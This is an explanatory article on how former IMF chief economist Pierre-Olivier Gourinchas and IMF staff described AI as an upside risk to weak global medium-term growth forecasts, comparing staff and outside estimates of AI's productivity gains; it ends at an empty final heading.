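# Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas on AI as an upside risk to global medium-term growth

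## The weak growth forecast and what the IMF means by an upside risk

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas is a French economist who was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from January 2022 to June 2026. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and publishes widely followed forecasts of the world economy. From January 2024 onward, Gourinchas said artificial intelligence (AI) could push global growth above those forecasts, which were weak by historical standards. The IMF calls this kind of possibility an "upside risk", which readers can easily mistake for a prediction.

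Gourinchas is an international macroeconomist at the University of California, Berkeley. When the IMF (2022) announced his appointment as chief economist, its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, praised his work on global imbalances, capital flows and the stability of the international monetary system. He returned to academia in summer 2026, and Silvana Tenreyro of the London School of Economics succeeded him on August 10. Shalal (2026), in *IMF appoints Silvana Tenreyro as chief economist, head of research*, wrote that the chief economist oversees the preparation of the IMF's regular forecasts and is one of its main public voices on the world economy.

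### Who speaks in the World Economic Outlook

The IMF publishes these forecasts in the World Economic Outlook (WEO), which comes out in full each April and October. The full report includes forecasts five years ahead for many indicators. Shorter updates in January and July contain only revised growth figures, covering two years and selected economies. In the WEO FAQ, IMF staff describe a "bottom-up" method in which country teams make their own projections, which the IMF then adds up and adjusts over several rounds until they are consistent with each other.

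The forecasting process also has a top-down stage, which the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office described in 2014 in *The WEO Forecasting Process*. A committee from several departments first exchanges views on commodity prices, financial markets and the largest economies, and country economists receive a common set of global conditions. They update their forecasts, relying heavily on spreadsheets and judgment, and the Research Department checks the results against one another. For instance, the current account balances of all countries should add up to roughly zero. The round takes three to four months.

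The committee concentrated on the near term, and the evaluators saw no sign that it gave country economists explicit guidance on the structural forces behind long-run growth. If that was still true a decade later, a worldwide productivity gain from AI would have entered the five-year forecast only as each country team decided to include it.

The Executive Board, which represents the member governments, discusses the forecasts but does not endorse them. They remain the views of IMF staff. According to the preface to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2024), the Research Department coordinated the analysis under the "general direction" of Gourinchas.

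Gourinchas provided general direction for the reports, but that doesn't make him their author. Nan Li and Diaa Noureldin led the work on the third chapter of the April 2024 report, which deals with medium-term growth, and Marina Tavares wrote its box on AI. Staff also produced the executive summary, the other chapters and boxes, and the January and July updates. Gourinchas signed the foreword, so a passage from it counts as his own view, as do posts under his byline on the IMF's blog and his remarks at press conferences and in interviews.

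These personal statements overlap, so it is easy to count one twice. In April 2024 The Edge Malaysia quoted a note Gourinchas had put online, "Numerous challenges remain, and decisive actions are needed", and the same words are in the foreword. When he repeats a staff estimate in his own text, it is fair to say he adopted it. A figure that appears only in a chapter is staff analysis published under his direction, and attributing it to him personally goes too far.

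### Baseline, risk and scenario

The baseline is the forecast IMF staff consider most likely, given stated assumptions. In April 2024 they assumed, among other things, that governments would keep to their established policies and that oil would average $78.61 a barrel that year. They described these assumptions as "working hypotheses rather than forecasts".

Forecasters use "risk" for any possible development outside the baseline, even a good one. An upside risk would make growth higher than forecast, and a downside risk would make it lower. A scenario is a model calculation of how far output would differ from the baseline under certain assumptions. It has no probability unless the forecasters assign one.

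Suppose the baseline puts growth five years from now at 3.0 percent, and economists calculate that growth would rise to 3.8 percent if firms widely adopted a new technology, a gain of 80 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). That calculation is a scenario, and the possibility that firms will adopt the technology widely is an upside risk. The forecast stays at 3.0 percent whether the chance of wide adoption is one in four or one in fifty. The forecasters would raise the baseline to 3.8 percent only if they came to see wide adoption as the most likely outcome. The technology would then no longer be an upside risk, and the risk would be a downside one, that adoption falls short of the forecast.

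An upside risk is something that the forecast leaves out, and forecasters need not expect it or even want it. In the IMF's *Disinflation amid Economic Resilience* (2024), the first chapter of the April report, staff listed four upside risks: extra government spending in a year of many elections, a faster fall in inflation that would let central banks cut interest rates sooner, productivity gains from AI, and quicker structural reform. Staff were not endorsing the election spending by listing it, and they warned that it could add to inflation and lead to a harsher correction later. Nor were they forecasting productivity gains from AI.

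IMF staff judged the risks to be broadly balanced, with a chance of slightly more than 20 percent that global growth in 2024 would exceed 3.8 percent and a chance of about 10 percent that it would fall below 2.0 percent. Those odds cover all kinds of shocks together, and only for one year, so they don't include a separate probability for a productivity boom from AI.

### The medium-term forecast

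Medium-term growth is the yearly rate that forecasters expect about five years ahead, when temporary booms and slumps should have passed. In April 2024 IMF staff put it at 3.1 percent for 2029, their lowest such forecast in decades. They had projected 3.6 percent in January 2020, just before the pandemic, and 4.9 percent in April 2008, before the worst of the global financial crisis. Actual growth averaged 3.8 percent a year in 2000–19. Because growth compounds, an economy growing at 3.8 percent a year would be about 45 percent larger after ten years, compared with about 36 percent larger at 3.1 percent.

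Li, Maggi and colleagues (2024), who wrote the third chapter, compared past forecasts with actual growth to check whether forecasters had simply become gloomier, and found no evidence of a pessimistic bias. The downgrades since 2008 affect nearly 82 percent of economies. Poorer countries tend to grow more slowly as they catch up with richer ones, but this explains only about a quarter of the decline in the global forecast.

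The chapter also separately projects growth of 2.8 percent in 2030, a percentage point below the 2000–19 average, unless governments carry out reforms or new technologies provide a boost. The same report gives 3.1 percent for 2029, but the two figures come from different methods, so the gap between them does not mean the IMF expected growth to drop by 0.3 points in one year. The 3.1 percent figure aggregates the country teams' forecasts. Li and colleagues built the 2.8 percent figure from the components of growth, using population projections, labor force participation by generation, investment estimates, and productivity trends.

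IMF staff called the two results broadly consistent, while Li and colleagues took theirs as a sign that growth could end up below the official forecast. Li and colleagues measured their scenarios from their own baseline, so the AI scenario's gain of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year is added to 2.8 percent rather than 3.1.

### Labor, capital and productivity

Behind the 2.8 percent lies a standard piece of accounting. An economy can produce more because more people work, or because it has more capital, such as machines, buildings and software. (When capital grows faster than the workforce, so that each worker has more of it, economists speak of capital deepening.) Whatever growth is left over is total factor productivity (TFP), a measure of how efficiently the economy uses its labor and capital. In symbols:

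growth of output = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labor's share of income × growth of labor)

Because of these shares, the 0.3 percent increase in the world's labor supply that Li and colleagues projected for 2030 adds only about 0.2 percentage points to growth. Their full breakdown follows.

| Contribution to world growth, percentage points a year | Average, 2000–19 | Projection for 2030 |
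|---|---|---|
| Labor | about 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capital | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| TFP | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Total growth, percent | 3.8 | 2.8 |

The 0.8 for labor follows from the statement that labor's contribution will fall to a quarter of its earlier average. The figures differ slightly from the total because of rounding.

Almost all of the projected loss comes from labor and capital. Yet Li and colleagues also found that TFP accounted for more than half of the slowdown, and Gourinchas called lower TFP growth the "main culprit" in his IMF foreword, *Global Economy Remains Resilient despite Uneven Growth; Challenges Lie Ahead* (2024). Both findings can be true because TFP's share refers to the slowdown that had already happened, not to the projected loss. In advanced economies TFP growth fell from 1.3 percent a year in 1995–2000 to 0.2 percent after the pandemic, and in emerging market economies it fell from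 2.5 percent in 2001–07 to 0.7 percent. The 2000–19 average in the table already includes much of that decline, so TFP growth has less room to fall below it. Aging populations and weak investment account for most of the further decline.

Investment had been weak for a long time. Business investment in the rich countries of the OECD was about 40 percent below its pre-crisis trend in 2021. Li and colleagues linked roughly half of the shortfall to slow growth, which gives firms little reason to expand because they expect little extra demand.

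Part of the productivity problem comes from misallocation rather than a shortage of inventions. Less productive firms hold capital and labor that more productive firms could use better. For example, a firm with political connections may survive on subsidies while a better competitor struggles to find workers. Economists detect misallocation by comparing how much extra revenue one more worker or machine would bring in at different firms in the same sector. The wider the gaps, the more output the economy loses by leaving resources where they are.

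Li and colleagues applied this test to 15 advanced and 5 emerging market economies and found that growing misallocation reduced their TFP growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year in 2000–19. Without it, TFP growth could have been 50 percent higher. In the United States, by contrast, allocation improved, adding 0.8 points a year. Because the sample covers only 20 economies and productivity in services is hard to measure, the 0.6 figure is best read as an estimate for the countries studied.

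Most of the deterioration arose within sectors. Some firms became more productive much faster than their rivals, and capital and workers were slow to move to them. Allocation eventually recovers, but Li and colleagues estimated that it takes 9 to 11 years to get halfway back to its long-term level.

### Why a productivity technology was the natural candidate

Few things can change the labor supply much by 2030, since nearly everyone who will be working then has already been born. Li and colleagues calculated that ambitious policies to draw more people into the labor force would add 0.16 percentage points to global growth, and that higher migration into advanced economies would add 0.2 points. High government debt limits public investment, and private investment depends on the growth that firms expect. The remaining source of growth is productivity, and productivity gains also tend to increase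 investment. In the chapter's reform scenario, governments bring their rules on competition, trade and finance 15 percent closer to American ones. This raises TFP growth by 0.7 points and, with the added investment, global growth by 1.2 points.

That is a bigger gain than the top of the staff's range for AI, and the biggest in any of the chapter's scenarios. But the reform scenario requires many governments to act on a scale that Li and colleagues admitted was uncommon in the past, whereas firms can adopt a new technology at least partly without waiting for legislation.

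AI also counted as an upside risk because of how the projection was made. Li and colleagues assumed that underlying technological progress would follow its long-term trend and slow down, because new ideas are getting harder to find, research employment is growing more slowly and education levels have stopped rising. Their baseline therefore excluded any technology strong enough to break that trend, and AI was the one they singled out.

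Even a strong AI effect would offset aging and weak investment without removing their causes, and it could worsen misallocation for some years. If a few firms gain from AI much sooner than the rest, capital and workers will probably be slow to move to them, as happened in the 2000s.

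## How AI entered his statements, 2023 to mid-2025

Gourinchas was worried about weak productivity growth before he began writing about AI as a possible way to raise it. In his foreword to the April 2023 WEO, the IMF's *It Was Never Going to Be an Easy Ride* (2023), he noted that forecasts of growth five years ahead had fallen from 4.6 percent in 2011 to 3.0 percent. He thought some of this decline was predictable, because growth slows as countries like China and South Korea catch up with richer ones. He called other causes "more ominous", including lasting damage from the pandemic, slower structural reform, and the danger that the world economy would split into blocs that innovate and adopt technology more slowly.

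He did not mention AI in that foreword, and it wasn't a main subject of his press briefing. The IMF's *Transcript of April 2023 World Economic Outlook Press Briefing* (2023) deals mostly with inflation and that spring's banking turmoil. The IMF's *WEO Update July 2023 Press Briefing Transcript* (2023) brings up slowing productivity again, but AI is still not among the main points.

By October he thought the medium-term picture was "becoming darker". In that month's foreword, the IMF's *Resilient Global Economy Is Limping Along, with Growing Divergences* (2023), he warned that poorer countries would take much longer to approach rich-country living standards, and that slow growth would leave governments with less room to spend. He recommended that governments begin structural reform with governance, business regulation and the rules on dealings with other countries, because progress there makes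 later reforms more effective. He also wanted them to respect World Trade Organization rules and to keep food and critical minerals moving across borders. AI does not appear in the foreword or among the main points in the IMF's *Transcript of October 2023 World Economic Outlook Press Briefing* (2023).

Gourinchas did not discuss AI in either of his 2023 forewords, where he explained why growth was weak and what could be done about it. He may have discussed it elsewhere that year, or answered a question about it.

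### January 2024

Gourinchas seems to have first mentioned AI in his WEO statements on January 30, 2024, in the IMF blog post *Global Economy Approaches Soft Landing, but Risks Remain* (2024). (In a soft landing, inflation comes down without a recession.) He considered the risks to the forecast balanced and named three on the upside. Inflation could fall faster than expected. Governments could put off planned budget cuts in a year full of elections. And "looking further ahead", rapid improvement in AI "could boost investment and spur rapid productivity growth", though with "significant challenges for workers". The World Economic Forum republished the post as *Global economy nears soft landing, says IMF* (2024).

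Gourinchas worded this cautiously. He wrote "could", gave no figure and put the effect at some later date. A January update covers only two years, so a faster fall in inflation might have changed the growth figures he was presenting, while a productivity boom from AI might have come too late to affect them. In the IMF's *Transcript of January 2024 WEO Update Press Briefing* (2024), the main upside risks are the two near-term ones, inflation and election-year budgets.

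The sentence also contains two separate claims about growth. Investment in AI adds to growth as soon as firms buy chips and build data centers, whether or not the technology turns out to be useful. Productivity rises only if firms then produce more with the labor and capital they have.

Others at the IMF had already weighed the gain against the harm to workers. Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's second-in-command, wrote in its magazine, *F&D* (2023), that early studies raised hopes of reversing the slowdown in productivity. She added that a positive net impact was "far from certain", because AI could help some workers and make other jobs obsolete.

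### The April 2024 foreword

Three months later, Gourinchas gave AI a more prominent place. In his April 2024 foreword, he discussed several challenges for the world economy and brought up AI under the fourth, weak medium-term growth. After blaming low TFP growth, and in particular the misallocation of capital and labor, he wrote, "Much hope rests on artificial intelligence (AI) delivering strong productivity gains".

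He reported that people were hopeful, but did not say who they were or whether he agreed with them. In the next sentence he gave his own judgment, writing that AI "may do so" but that he also saw a high potential for "serious disruptions" in labor and financial markets. He did not describe the chance of a gain as high, so his warning was stronger than his endorsement. That doesn't mean he thought disruption was the more likely outcome, since something can have a high potential for harm and still be improbable.

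The warning was also broader than in January, when he had mentioned only workers. He now included financial markets, though he didn't explain in the foreword what kind of trouble he had in mind. The passage no longer mentioned investment, which he had said in January AI could boost.

He also did not call AI an upside risk in the foreword. IMF staff did so in the same report and again in slides from May 2024, where they listed "spurs to productivity from artificial intelligence" on the upside. Gourinchas's own clearest use of the idea in this period is in the January post.

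### His conditions for a gain

In the April 2024 foreword, Gourinchas set three conditions for "harnessing the potential of AI for all": better digital infrastructure, investment in human capital, and international agreement on "global rules of the road". The words "for all" matter because a rich country with good networks and skilled workers could become more productive without any international agreement, which would raise world growth somewhat. His conditions are meant to spread the gain widely, which would also make it larger worldwide. He didn't explain how each condition would raise growth, but the reasoning is fairly standard.

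Digital infrastructure includes broadband and data centers. A firm without a reliable connection cannot use most AI services, so better infrastructure lets more firms adopt them. Suppose an AI tool raises output by 4 percent at the firms that use it. Total output rises by about 1 percent if those firms produce a quarter of a country's output, and by about 2 percent if they produce half. Building the networks is also investment, so it contributes to growth through capital as well as TFP.

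Human capital is the education and skill of the workforce. People who know how to use the tool well will get more out of it, so the 4 percent in the example might become 5 or 6. Training also helps people find other work if AI takes over their tasks. If they remain unemployed, the economy loses what they used to produce, which offsets part of the gain at firms that adopted AI.

The "global rules of the road" are harder to connect to growth, and Gourinchas did not say what they should contain. If countries had compatible rules on data or safety, a company could offer the same AI product in many of them. This would counter the slow spread of technology between blocs that he had feared in April 2023. Rules could also limit the disruption he warned about. But strict rules can delay adoption, which would postpone or prevent some of the growth. The effect therefore depends on what countries agree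 to, which is less true of broadband or education.

He repeated the three conditions in a blog post, *Global Economy Remains Resilient Despite Uneven Growth, Challenges Ahead* (2024), and advised governments to stay alert to disruptions in labor and financial markets. The IMF's *Transcript of April 2024 World Economic Outlook Press Briefing* (2024) contains much the same message, that AI could raise productivity but also be seriously disruptive, and that countries would need infrastructure and regulation.

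All this costs money, and in the same foreword Gourinchas urged governments to reduce their deficits. He was aware of the conflict, since he counted "digital transformation" among the growing demands on public budgets. The conflict is sharpest in low-income countries, which have the most to build. He had just noted that their growth forecasts were falling and that the damage from the pandemic looked worse there than before, so they had little to spend. He recommended that they raise more revenue at home and carry out reforms to attract investment.

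### Other concerns take over

He did not mention AI in his next blog post, *Global Growth Steady Amid Slowing Disinflation and Rising Policy Uncertainty* (2024), published that July. He was concerned that stubborn inflation would keep interest rates high and that governments were doing too little about their debts. He also worried about trade. According to the IMF's *Press Conference* (2024), countries imposed more than 3,000 trade-restricting measures in 2023, up from 1,000 in 2019. To improve medium-term growth, Gourinchas recommended better allocation of resources, better education and "faster and greener innovation", which could include AI, though he didn't say so.

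In October 2024 he centered his argument on a "policy triple pivot", in which central banks would lower interest rates, governments would bring their debts under control, and countries would carry out reforms to raise growth. He considered the reforms the hardest part. In his foreword, the IMF's *The Global Battle against Inflation Is Almost Won* (2024), he wrote that higher productivity was the only way to meet many challenges, from aging populations to climate change. He did not bring up AI there, but called for domestic reforms that "boost technology and innovation" and increase competition and private investment, and discussed how governments could win public support for them. He made the same case without AI in his blog post, *As Inflation Recedes, Global Economy Needs Policy Triple Pivot*, and AI was not a main topic in the IMF's *Transcript of World Economic Outlook October 2024 Press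 Briefing* (2024).

In the October 2024 WEO, Gourinchas's staff at the IMF raised their forecast for emerging Asia partly because heavy investment in AI had led to surging demand for semiconductors and electronics. The baseline therefore already included AI spending, but not a possible productivity gain from AI. Gourinchas did not mention this in his foreword.

The IMF's *Transcript of World Economic Outlook (WEO) Update, January 2025* (2025) gives a forecast of steady 3.3 percent growth and describes the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the surge in inflation as shocks now in the past.

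That changed on April 2, when the United States announced nearly universal tariffs. IMF staff had almost finished their forecast and had to redo it in less than ten days, when it usually takes more than two months. Most of Gourinchas's foreword to the April 2025 WEO is about the consequences of the tariffs. He saw risks as "firmly tilted to the downside", and the upside he named was an easing of the trade conflict.

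He returned to AI near the end, under the last of five policy priorities. He wrote that countries could raise TFP by removing obstacles to innovation and exploiting technological breakthroughs, and that generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or computer code) offered "such a promise". They should prepare to "harness it responsibly" by building digital infrastructure and acquiring the necessary skills. These were two of his three conditions from 2024, but he no longer mentioned the third, global rules for AI. Only the word "responsibly" replaced his earlier warning about labor and financial markets.

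In January 2024, Gourinchas had said that AI could raise investment and productivity. His account of the tariffs suggests they could hinder both, though he did not connect them with AI. He expected the tariffs to lower productivity, because countries would put more resources into goods they make inefficiently and firms would face less competition and have less reason to innovate. He also expected uncertainty about trade to lead many firms to put off investment.

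Tariffs were still the main subject in July 2025, and Gourinchas did not mention AI in his opening remarks, *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2025*. He raised the 2025 growth forecast from 2.8 to 3.0 percent, mainly because trade tensions had eased a little and firms had rushed to ship goods before new tariffs took effect. He warned about threats to central bank independence and again recommended structural reforms for long-term productivity. In other comments the IMF released on the July forecast, he named breakthroughs in trade talks and structural reform as the upsides.

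### What changed and what stayed the same

| Date and text | What he said about AI | Main concerns or remedies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, foreword | Nothing | Inflation, bank failures, rival blocs |
| October 2023, foreword | Nothing | Structural reform, international cooperation |
| January 2024, blog post | An upside risk that could raise investment and productivity, with challenges for workers | Inflation, public debt |
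| April 2024, foreword | "Much hope" of productivity gains, with a high potential for disruption; three conditions | Inflation, public debt, misallocation |
| July 2024, blog post | Nothing | Interest rates, public debt, trade restrictions |
| October 2024, foreword and blog post | Nothing | The "triple pivot" |
| April 2025, foreword | A "promise" to harness responsibly, with infrastructure and skills | Tariffs |
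| July 2025, opening remarks | Nothing | Tariffs, central bank independence, structural reform |

Whenever Gourinchas mentioned AI, he treated it as a possible source of productivity growth and never as something the forecast relied on. In both spring forewords, he also said the benefits depended partly on what governments did. His diagnosis hardly changed from 2023 onward. He said medium-term growth was weak and countries needed to become more productive.

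His warnings about AI concerned workers in January 2024 and labor and financial markets in April 2024, but were reduced to a single adverb in April 2025. This doesn't show that he had become less worried, because the April 2025 passage is a few sentences of policy advice in a foreword about a trade shock, and nothing in it suggests he had reconsidered the dangers. Calling AI a "promise" there also doesn't show that he thought a gain had become more likely, because he was telling governments how to prepare, whereas in January 2024 he was listing things that could make growth higher than forecast.

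The texts in which he didn't mention AI are also weak evidence of his views. He left it out in July and October 2024, then returned to it in April 2025 with a message close to the one he had given a year earlier. The simplest explanation for the omission is that inflation, debt and trade were more urgent. Still, if he had thought an AI boom was central to the outlook, he would probably have mentioned it in October 2024, when productivity was one of his main themes.

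He also gave neither odds nor a size for the AI gain in the January 2024 post or in either of the forewords where he discussed it, though he used numbers for other risks. In April 2023 he estimated a roughly 15 percent chance of a downturn severe enough to bring growth in world output per person close to zero. In July 2025 he said that a return to much higher tariffs would leave global output 0.3 percent lower in 2026. The third chapter of the April 2024 report included a staff estimate for AI. Gourinchas cited that chapter in his foreword to explain the slowdown in growth but left out the estimate.

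## The estimated size of the gain

Marina Tavares estimated that AI could raise the world's productivity by 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year over a decade. She sorted jobs by how AI was likely to affect them, simulated the effect on the British economy, and scaled the result to the rest of the world. Her estimate appears in a two-page box in the chapter by Li and colleagues, but Gourinchas did not include it in his April 2024 foreword.

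### Sorting the jobs

IMF staff call a job exposed if AI could perform or change many of its tasks. They started from an index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who compared what AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires. By this measure, about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, 40 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries, where more people farm or do other manual work.

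AI may help or hurt an exposed worker, so staff also rated occupations by complementarity, or how likely AI is to assist the person doing the job instead of replacing them. A judge and a telemarketer both work mostly with words, but people are much more likely to insist on a human judge. About half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies are complementary. Jobs that are both highly exposed and highly complementary make up 27 percent of employment there, 16 percent in emerging markets and 8 percent in low-income countries.

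These percentages are shares of jobs and don't measure how much more a country would produce. Tavares needed a model to estimate that.

### The British simulation

Tavares fitted the model to the United Kingdom because its economy is highly exposed to AI and data are available on what assets households own. In the model, AI takes over some of people's tasks, makes people in complementary jobs more productive, and can raise productivity throughout the economy, which encourages firms to invest and hire.

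In a scenario with high complementarity alone, British output ends up almost 10 percent higher, with only a small increase in TFP. In a second scenario, where AI also raises productivity generally, output rises by 16 percent and TFP by almost 4 percent. Both results compare the economy before AI with the economy once it has fully adjusted, and most of the gain arrives in the first ten years.

Most of the gain also comes from capital deepening. In the high-productivity scenario, TFP directly accounts for less than 4 of the 16 points, and investment for most of the rest. In a textbook growth model where capital earns a third of all income, a 4 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output by only about 6 percent, because higher productivity makes extra machines and software worth buying. The British figure is much bigger, probably because of automation. When software takes over tasks from people,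 firms need more capital and less labor to produce the same thing. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a later IMF staff paper that Tavares co-wrote, explains that the British model assumes labor's share of income will fall as quickly as it did during earlier automation.

People have to pay for the capital and replace it when it wears out, so a 16 percent rise in output does not let them consume 16 percent more. Incomes rise for all workers in the simulation, but by only 2 percent for those on low incomes and almost 14 percent for those on high incomes.

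Tavares put the British gain at 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year and called it a gain in productivity. "Productivity" here most likely means output per worker, which includes the effect of having more capital. The range fits output growth much better than total factor productivity, since output gains of 10 to 16 percent over a decade are just under 1 to 1.5 percent a year. It can't be total factor productivity, because a 4 percent gain over ten years is only 0.4 percent a year.

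The world estimates apply the same range to two different quantities. Tavares wrote that AI could raise productivity by 0.1 to 0.8 percent a year, while Li and colleagues wrote in the main chapter that it could add 10 to 80 basis points (0.1 to 0.8 percentage points) to growth. If the number of people working stays the same, output per worker and total output grow at the same rate, and the two statements agree. If AI permanently pushes people out of work, total output grows more slowly than output per worker, and the chapter's estimate is too optimistic.

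### From Britain to the world

Tavares expected many emerging and developing economies to gain less than half as much as the United Kingdom, mainly because fewer of their workers are in jobs that are exposed to AI and complemented by it. These economies also tend to have weaker digital infrastructure and fewer skilled workers. Li and colleagues concluded that AI would widen the income gap between rich and poor countries.

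Tavares described this step only briefly, but Cerutti and colleagues published a formula for a similar one. They multiplied a country's exposure by its preparedness, an IMF index of infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and divided the result by the same product for a benchmark country. In the part of the economy that produces mainly for the home market, such as construction and most services, low-income countries score 0.47 on exposure and 0.35 on preparedness, while the United States scores 0.67 and 0.77. Low-income countries therefore get about 32 percent of the American productivity gain in this sector.

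Scaling of this kind can explain the top of the world range but not the bottom. The top, 0.8 points, is about half of Britain's 1.5, but the bottom, 0.1, is a ninth of Britain's 0.9. Advanced economies produce about 60 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so if they all gained 0.9 points and everyone else gained nothing, the world would still gain more than 0.5. (The WEO gives poorer countries more weight, which lowers this figure, but not close to 0.1.) The bottom of the range must therefore reflect a worse case than either British scenario. Li and colleagues wrote that the outcome depends on how widely AI is adopted and on whether it replaces or assists workers, so very limited adoption is a plausible explanation.

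### What the range would do to growth

A gain of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points from AI would raise the growth projected for 2030 from 2.8 percent to between 2.9 and 3.6 percent, still below the earlier average of 3.8 percent. That would close between a tenth and four-fifths of the gap.

With annual growth of 2.8 percent, the world economy would be 32 percent larger after ten years, compared with 33 percent at 2.9 percent growth and 42 percent at 3.6 percent. AI would therefore leave output about 1 to 8 percent higher than it would be otherwise. In the British simulation, the economy settles at its new level and growth falls back once most of the adjustment is over. The extra growth is temporary unless AI keeps producing new gains.

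The chapter has other scenarios that start from the same baseline:

| Scenario | Effect on global growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Structural reforms that reduce misallocation | +1.2 |
| Wide adoption of AI | +0.1 to +0.8 |
| Better use of women's talents in emerging and developing economies | about +0.25 |
| More migration to advanced economies | +0.2 |
| Higher labor force participation | +0.16 |
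| Persistently high public debt | −0.05 to −0.15 |
| Division of the world economy into rival blocs | −0.1 to −0.8 |

Only the reforms would bring growth back above its old average without help from anything else. They would raise it to 4.0 percent.

The largest estimated loss from fragmentation would cancel the largest estimated gain from AI. The loss is 0.1 points if an American and a Chinese bloc each shift some trade toward friendly countries, and 0.8 points if every region brings some of its trade home. Even the larger estimate leaves out the knowledge that countries gain through trade. The two effects can't simply be added, because fragmentation could also shrink the gain from AI. Cerutti and colleagues simulated a world in which poorer countries other than China have limited access to advanced chips and data. After ten years, those countries' output had increased by about 1 percentage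 point less than it would have with full access.

### Weak points in the estimate

Basing the estimate on a single country matters because much of the gain comes from investment, and a British firm can usually borrow more cheaply than a firm in a low-income country. Two countries with equally exposed workers could therefore end up with quite different amounts of new capital, and adjusting for exposure and preparedness only partly accounts for this.

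Both British scenarios also assume high complementarity. The staff's judgments about which jobs AI would assist predate the wide use of AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. If agents can do whole jobs that staff expected AI only to assist, more people will lose work or wages. The effect on output is less clear. Firms would save more on labor, but until the displaced workers found other jobs, the economy would lose what they used to produce.

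A subtler problem is that the exposure measure can't capture general progress in AI since researchers built it. Staff count an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median occupation. If AI became better at everything, all the scores would rise, including the median, and the share of highly exposed jobs would stay about the same. The measure is still useful for comparing countries.

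IMF staff nevertheless repeated the range of 0.1 to 0.8 points in the January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update*. They now described it plainly as extra growth per year in the medium term, depending on how fast AI spreads and how much countries improve their readiness for it. They gave no source or new calculation for the numbers, so the repetition adds little evidence for them.

### The low estimate and the high ones

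The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, which implies that the gain in TFP is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks.

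Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework and got a median of 6.8 percent, ten times as much. Cerutti and colleagues set out the assumptions behind both:

| Assumption or result | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Exposed tasks where using AI is profitable | 23 percent | 50 percent |
| All tasks affected (the two multiplied) | 4.6 percent | 30 percent |
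| Saving on labor costs in those tasks | 27 percent | 40 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent |

Multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the labor saving on those tasks gives 1.2 percent for Acemoglu and 12 percent for Aghion and Bunel. The final figures are a little over half as large because labor is only part of production costs. Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will affect, since Aghion and Bunel's share is more than six times Acemoglu's, while their labor saving is only one and a half times as large.

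The IMF's range is for output, so it should be compared with Acemoglu's estimate for GDP rather than his TFP figure of about 0.07 points a year, which is below the range. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his GDP estimate as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, or 0.11 to 0.16 points a year. That is just inside the bottom of the IMF's range, although his figure is for the United States and the IMF's is for the world.

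OECD economists got higher estimates. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024) estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 to growth in output per worker. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) raised the TFP range slightly, to 0.3 to 0.7 points, and estimated gains up to 50% smaller in other G7 countries. The OECD team adapted Acemoglu's framework, so the difference from his estimate comes mainly from the inputs, especially how many activities AI can improve and how quickly firms adopt it. In a related policy brief, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) compared slow, medium and fast adoption and estimated gains in output per worker of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the most exposed G7 countries.

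IMF staff have also produced lower figures since 2024. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Productivity in Europe*, estimated that AI would raise European TFP by about 1 percent over five years, or 0.2 points a year, with much larger gains in richer countries. Cerutti and colleagues estimated that AI would raise world output by 1.3 percent after ten years in a low scenario and by nearly 4 percent in a high one, or 0.13 to 0.4 points a year. The top of that range is half as high as the top of the range in Tavares's box.

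Cerutti and colleagues took their TFP gains from the same British simulations, so their lower figure reflects a smaller investment response rather than more pessimism about the technology. In their model, each point of TFP comes with about 1.6 points of output, close to the ratio in the chapter's reform scenario, compared with about 4 in the British high-productivity scenario. They did not model the replacement of workers, which probably explains most of the gap. The 0.8 at the top of the older range therefore depends heavily on automation leading to a lot of investment.

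Two other IMF-related figures fit the newer model. In April 2025, TechCentral's *AI to boost global GDP by 0.5% annually* reported an IMF estimate of about 0.5 percent a year for 2025–2030. This roughly matches Cerutti and colleagues' high scenario, in which output rises by 2.4 percent over the first five years. A year later, New Kerala's *AI Boom's Productivity Paradox*, a report on an interview with Gourinchas, listed a potential boost of 0.1 to 0.4 percent a year, almost exactly Cerutti and colleagues' ten-year range.

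World Bank economists surveyed the research in *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), found estimates from 0.07 to about 1 point a year, and built global scenarios on them. TFP growth rises by 0.6 points in one scenario and by 1 point in another. In a third, it matches the best decade of productivity growth on record in any country, reaching 2.7 percent, about 1.9 points above the baseline. These figures are higher than the IMF's largely because the economists gave poor countries the same gain as rich ones, which they acknowledged makes the scenarios upper bounds.

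In percentage points a year, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | Place | TFP | Output or output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavares, in Li and colleagues | World | not given | 0.1–0.8 |
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.07 | 0.11–0.16 |
| OECD | United States | 0.25–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Misch and colleagues | Europe | about 0.2 | not given |
| Cerutti and colleagues | World | 0.08–0.24 | 0.13–0.4 |
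| World Bank, first two scenarios | World | 0.6–1.0 | 0.6–1.0 |

The World Bank's two columns are the same because its economists left out any extra investment. Including it would have raised their output figures.

### What faster AI progress would change

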